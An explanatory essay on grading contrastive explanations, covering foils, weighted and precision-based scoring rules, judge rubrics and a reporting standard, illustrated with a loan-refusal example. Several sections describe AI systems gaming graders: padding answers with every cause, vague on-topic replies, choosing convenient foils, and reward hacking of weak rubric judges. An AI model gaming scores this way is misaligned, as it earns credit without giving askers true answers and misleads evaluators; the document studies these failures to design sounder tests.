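More than one circuit can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical tasks, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that different algorithms could fit the same network.

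Correct explanations of the same network sometimes differ because they use different contrasts. For example, a network might have two internal units, each of which switches on if input 1 or input 2 is on, and an output that is on if either unit is on. If we hold the second unit off, the first reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. If we hold the second unit on, the output is always on, and the first unit seems to do nothing. The value we hold a unit at is a baseline, so two researchers who use different baselines are asking different questions and can both be right.

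When both researchers use "off", one might report the first unit as the circuit and the other might report the second. These reports don't conflict either, because each unit is enough, just as the racket and the shorts were. It would be a mistake to claim that only one unit matters.

Some interpretations are incompatible. Suppose two researchers study the same unit in a model that judges loan applications. One concludes that it detects high debt, and the other that it detects a short credit history. If the applicants with high debt in their data are exactly those with short histories, both claims fit every result. Stating a foil doesn't make both true, because the claims give incompatible accounts of what the unit responds to. To tell which is right, the researchers need to test an applicant with high debt and a long history, or one with low debt and a short history. Until someone runs that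 test, a grader should record the disagreement as unresolved.

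## Setting the score and reporting it

After sorting the errors from the legitimate disagreements, the evaluator needs a rule for turning verdicts into a score. Four rules are common or easy to apply:

- Match one reference answer.
- Match any accepted answer.
- Score the answer on the stated foil.
- Score it on each foil the question allows, then average the results, giving more weight to the foils askers more often have in mind.

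Most of the evidence about these rules comes from factual questions, not why-questions. There, different readings of a question play the part of foils.

### What each rule rewards

For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers, although earlier work with these questions had assumed one each. For example, the first Harry Potter film came out on 4 November 2001 if the asker means the London premiere and on 16 November if they mean the general release.

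Grading against a single reference answer marks many correct answers wrong. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to look for further valid answers to about 50,000 training questions and found some for 19% of them. The figure was 27.6% for MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Some of the new answers differ from the reference only in detail. For example, the two answers to a question about where a man died are Constantinople and a palace in Constantinople.

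Such errors can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong method. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compares rules for deciding when to trust a model's answer. Exact matching to reference answers favoured rules that human graders ranked as worse than using the model's stated confidence. At a 50% cut-off, those rules accepted 28.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 2.8 more wrong ones.

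A reference answer can also assume a foil that nobody noticed. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about company reports that have two defensible answers. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps division. Five annotators read such questions with the relevant passage and recorded the answer they would put in a key. They were unanimous on 93% of the items and reported noticing a second answer in fewer than 8% of cases. Someone checking their agreement would not have learned that the key covered only one reading.

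Accepting any valid answer avoids this problem but gives credit for luck. Wang and colleagues also graded answers to 200 AmbigQA questions in two ways. GPT-4o scored 84% when any accepted answer counted and 39% when the answer had to fit one specified reading. For the three models they tested, the first score was 2.1 to 2.3 times the second. The more generous score is therefore a poor measure of whether an asker would get the answer they wanted. These ratios don't show that the models are bad at choosing readings, because a model that always picked one of two valid readings at random would have a ratio of 2.

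On the company reports, Wang and colleagues found an even larger gap. With access to the relevant passage, GPT-4o gave answers that matched the reading a non-expert would assume in 37.0% of cases and the intended reading in 12.1%. Part of this gap arises because they dropped questions whose intended answer related models could often guess. Five models scored between 90% and 95% when told which reading was intended. Stating the reading before scoring therefore helps show whether a model gets a question wrong because it doesn't know the answer or because it doesn't know which reading is meant.

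The instructions for such a judge can be short. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the judge one interpretation of the question and instructions to score the answer from 0 to 10, penalising it for leaving out what the asker wanted or adding irrelevant information. For a why-question, the foil would replace the interpretation.

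If nobody stated the foil and no particular asker matters more than the rest, the evaluator can use the weighted average:

expected score = sum over foils of (weight of the foil × score on that foil)

The same problem arises in search, where a query like "jaguar" can mean the animal or the car. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) credits Agrawal and colleagues with a family of measures that average over users' intentions in this way. The weights for grading explanations come from the survey described earlier. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses datasets whose weights come from co-occurrence counts in large text collections, but how often people write about an answer is a poor guide to what a particular group of askers has in mind.

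### Scoring the explanations of Ana's refusal

Suppose a survey finds that 50% of people who read Ana's question think she is comparing herself with Ben, 30% think she means last year, and 20% think she means the average applicant. For each foil, an answer gets 1 if it names the factor that lowered her score most, and 0 otherwise. To discourage long lists, we multiply that 1 or 0 by the answer's *precision*, which here is the fraction of its named factors that lowered her score at all compared with that foil.

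"Your credit history is short" gets 1 for Ben and 0 for the other two foils, so its expected score is .5. An answer that lists income, credit history and debt without saying what it is comparing always includes the largest factor. But only one of the three lowered her score compared with Ben, and only one did compared with last year. All three did compared with the average applicant. Its expected score is

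.5 × 1/3 + .3 × 1/3 + .2 × 1 = .47

The table compares the four rules. For the first, the reference answer is "short credit history", and the grader accepts any answer that contains it.

| Answer | One reference | Any accepted answer | Stated foil (last year) | Weighted foils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 1 | 1 | 0 | .5 |
| Debt | 0 | 1 | 1 | .3 |
| Income | 0 | 1 | 0 | .2 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
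| All three factors, no contrasts | 1 | 1 | .33 | .47 |
| Each factor with its contrast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last answer might read: "Ben has five years of credit history and you have two. Your debt has gone from 1 to 5 since last year. The main difference between you and the average applicant is your lower income." It gets full marks because each claim is correct for its own foil, and Ana can pick out the part she wanted. Under the first two rules, it scores no higher than the bare list.

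Covering every reading of a question is practical only when there are few of them. *ASQA* (2022), which builds on AmbigQA, requires one paragraph that covers all the readings. Some questions had as many as 46, and the dataset leaves out the 417 questions with more than six. When a why-question has more than a handful of foils, a system should ask which one the person means or answer for the likeliest few.

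An average can also hide who gets a bad answer. A score of .5 for "short credit history" means half the askers get exactly what they wanted and the other half get nothing useful. Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025), in *Diversification as Risk Minimization*, give an example in which 51% of users want one thing, 49% want another, and a standard weighted measure gives its best score to a page of results that ignores the 49%. They propose also measuring how badly a system does for the worst-served share of users, with the evaluator choosing how large that share is.

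On the weighted average, "short credit history" beats the bare list by .5 to .47. For the worst-served half of Ana's readers, the list scores higher, at .33 to 0. If many different people will read the same explanation, the evaluator should report both the average and the worst-half score. The evaluator should not look only at the single worst-served foil because, as Takehi and colleagues point out, a reading that almost nobody intends could then determine the score.

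### Listing every cause

If a grader gives credit for each accepted cause and doesn't penalize anything else in the answer, the best strategy is to list every possible cause. This matters most when developers train a system on the score. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions and rewarded it for covering items on a checklist. Its answers covered more items but became almost four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 47% to 26%. A stronger model preferred these answers to those the small model gave before this training only 3% of the time.

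Adding two checklist items, one against padding and one against false claims, raised that figure only to 4%, probably because two items have little weight among many. Building precision into the formula worked much better. The resulting answers kept most of the extra coverage, were less than half as long as those from the plain checklist, and won 68% of the comparisons.

AmbigQA's scoring formula also includes precision:

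precision = total credit ÷ number of answers given

recall = total credit ÷ number of accepted answers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Ana's three factors are the accepted answers, an answer that names one of them has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of .5. Naming all three raises the F1 to 1, and adding her postcode lowers it to .86. So F1 penalises false causes, but a bare list of all the true ones gets full marks.

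To fix this, Min and colleagues also had systems rewrite the question for each answer, and gave credit only to the extent that the rewrite matched the key's. One version of the score compares the words each rewrite adds or removes. If the key changes "Who made the play The Crucible?" to "Who wrote the play The Crucible?", a system that only adds "in 2012" gets no credit, even though most of its words match. A bare list of Ana's factors would also get no credit, because it doesn't change the question. Comparing words is crude, since "Who authored the play The Crucible?" would get only half credit, but a grader who reads for meaning can apply the same idea.

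The precision penalty in the loan example is weaker. With weights of .5, .3 and .2, listing everything scores slightly less than the best single factor. If all three foils were equally likely, each single factor would score .33 and the full list .56, so listing everything would be the best strategy. A stricter rule gives an answer 0 on any foil for which the answer names a factor that didn't lower her score. The list then scores .2 with the original weights and .33 with equal ones, so it never beats the best single factor in this example.

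A penalty for extra material should not apply to useful background. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) classifies answers with accurate and relevant additions separately from answers with errors. An explanation can likewise mention Ana and Ben's equal incomes as background without losing marks.

### Staying vague

A system can also avoid being wrong by saying very little. "Your financial profile did not meet our requirements" is true of everyone the lender refuses, so it can't explain why Ana's result differed from Ben's. A careless grader might still pass it because it is about the right subject.

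*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines 53,447 cases in which a model judge gave credit that three stronger models all rejected. In 21% of them, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. In 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never stated. In another 17%, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. A judge would make this last mistake if it accepted "your debt" when the key requires "your debt is higher than last year".

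Training on the score made the problem worse when the judge was weak. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly earned credit rejected by the stronger models rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. *MetaRubric* (2026) likewise describes "vacuous credit" for content that an answer leaves out, and finds that the training score can rise while stronger judges' scores fall.

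The answer key should therefore list what an answer must contain, such as the factor, the direction of the difference and the comparison case. A judge can quote the words that meet each requirement and give no credit if there are none. An answer should also have to meet all the requirements. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that when a score adds up separate criteria, a system can make up for missing a critical one by meeting several easy ones. An explanation that is polite, clear and full of figures should still fail if the cause it gives doesn't account for the contrast.

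Penalties for vagueness may encourage systems to make up a specific cause. If a false cause and "I don't know" both get 0, a system loses no points by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating in the instructions how confident a system should be before it answers. One way to set that threshold is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −p for a false cause. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above p ÷ (1 + p), which is 50% when p is 1 and 75% when p is 3. A true cause that fits another foil should get 0 instead of the penalty, because the system misread the question rather than inventing a fact.

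### Choosing a convenient foil

When a question doesn't state its foil, a system can pick whichever comparison is easiest to answer. It might tell Ana that she has more debt than someone who owes nothing, which is true but probably not what she asked. The evaluator's list of allowed foils prevents this, since any comparison not on it has a weight of 0.

A system can also learn which foil is most popular and always use it. On questions like Ana's, it could score .5 by always naming the factor that separates her from Ben, without reading the rest of the conversation. To detect this, a test should include conversations where the context points to a less common foil. If Ana has just said that the lender approved her last year, an answer that compares her with Ben should fail.

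Evaluators too can choose foils and weights that favor the result they want. Suppose one system always cites Ana's credit history and another always cites her debt. With the weights above, the first wins by .5 to .3. If the weights on the Ben and last-year foils are swapped, the second wins by the same margin. The evaluator should therefore publish the foils and weights before seeing any answers, just as lenders should fix in advance how they select explanations.

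### When a single answer is right

Sometimes a rule outside the conversation sets the contrast. A form may allow only one "main reason for refusal". If its instructions define this as the factor that lowered the applicant's score most compared with the average applicant, the only correct entry for Ana is her income. A grader should reject "short credit history" even though it would answer a question about Ben. Without a definition of "main", the lender can't use the totals from its forms to find out why it refuses people.

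In court, the legal question can also determine which cause is relevant. If the court must decide whether a drunk driver caused a crash, it may ask whether the crash would have happened had the driver been sober. The bald tyre may also have contributed, but naming it doesn't answer that question. A different legal question, such as whether the garage was negligent, may depend on the tyre.

Someone making a repair usually needs a starting point more than a complete list of causes. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined 289 records of AI agents working together on a task and marked the steps that caused failures. All three marked the same step in only 16% of cases, and 56% of the marked steps were chosen by just one expert. One reason is that the experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done. An expert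 who expects the agents to search the web first will blame a different step from one who thinks they could start by writing code.

In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, so a developer can start at the top. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but a step that only one expert marked may still be the real fault. After trying a repair, the developer can run the system again, and the result is better evidence than the vote.

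One answer is also enough when every allowed foil leads to the same cause. If Ana's debt were the only figure that differed from Ben's, from last year's and from the average applicant's, "your debt is higher" would get full marks whichever comparison she had in mind.

### What to report

The reporting standard below combines the methods described so far. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The figures in the last column are invented for an example in which two graders each judge the same system's explanations of 200 loan refusals where the applicants didn't state a foil.

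| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foils | The foils and weights, who set them, and when | Another applicant .5, last year .3, average applicant .2; from a survey of 100 past applicants, before testing |
| Answer key | The accepted causes for each foil, the kind of reason wanted, and who checked the key | Causes only; two people wrote it and a third checked it against the lender's rule |
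| Scoring rule | The formula and any penalties | Weighted foils, multiplied by precision |
| Score | The average, and the score for the worst-served askers | .58 on average; .31 for the worst-served half |
| Agreement, all items | Percentage and a chance-corrected figure | 70%, kappa .40 |
| Agreement, same foil | The same figures for items where the graders recorded the same foil | 90%, kappa .80 (140 items) |
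| Errors | Disagreements in which at least one grader was wrong, and shared errors found by checking a sample of agreements | 23 disagreements; 3 shared errors in a sample of 50 |
| Legitimate disagreements | Cases where both graders were right for their own foils | 30 |
| Unresolved cases | The number, and what evidence would settle them | 7; the lender's records for those applicants |

The two graders agreed on 70% of the items and disagreed on 60. Under the procedure for separating errors from legitimate disagreements, 23 of the 60 were errors, 30 came from reading the question differently, and 7 fell into a third category. The agreement rate alone would hide the fact that half of the disagreements came from different readings. The 23 errors show that the graders need more practice in testing causes.

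The unresolved cases also make the score uncertain. If all seven were scored as failures to get the .58, scoring them as full passes would raise it to .615, so a second system that scored .60 would not clearly be better.

The answer key needs checking because even carefully made keys contain mistakes. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reviews AmbigQA's key and finds missing readings, duplicates and false answers. Some questions labelled ambiguous have only one answer unless someone changes the question. One person is also unlikely to find every reading. When Min and colleagues compared answer lists that two workers had made separately, the average F1 was only 60.8%, so they had another worker check and combine the lists for the test questions.

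### Objections

Grading this way takes more work than matching answers to a list. Three experts in the study by In and colleagues spent 346 hours on 289 records, about 72 minutes per record. Much of the work comes from leaving the foil open. If test builders write the foil into the question, they need no survey and can keep a much shorter key. Language models can do some of the remaining work. Zhang and colleagues had four models check each candidate answer, and people agreed with 96% of a sample of the answers that at least three models accepted. Wang and colleagues estimate that writing and checking 1,000 questions with two readings each would cost about $309 in model fees, not counting pay for the people who check a sample. Explanations of real events will cost more, because someone has to investigate the causes.

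Another worry is that developers could use foils to excuse any bad answer, by saying that it answered a different question. This defence works only if the foil was on the list beforehand and the cause explains that contrast. No comparison in the loan example makes "your postcode" correct, and if Ana names Ben, none makes "your debt" correct. Counting errors separately also stops a developer from presenting many false claims as differences of opinion. The worry is more serious when the list of foils is long and loosely worded. The faults in AmbigQA's key show that people do add readings that a question doesn't support, which is a reason to have someone independent check the list.

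The most serious objection is that whoever chooses the foils decides which explanations count as good. A lender could allow only comparisons with the average applicant, and the correct answer to most complaints would then be that the applicant earns too little. An explanation could get full marks without addressing why a man with the same finances got the loan. Weights from a survey may not help, because a comparison that matters greatly to a small group will have a low weight.

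Requiring evaluators to say who chose the foils makes this easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. Letting applicants and outside auditors add foils before testing begins helps more, as does having the evaluator publish a separate score for each foil, including those with low weights. When a real person states a contrast, the evaluator should grade the explanation on that contrast even if the official list omits it. If a lender refuses to collect or release the figures needed for the comparison, the evaluator should record the question as unresolved rather than replace it with one the lender is willing to answer.
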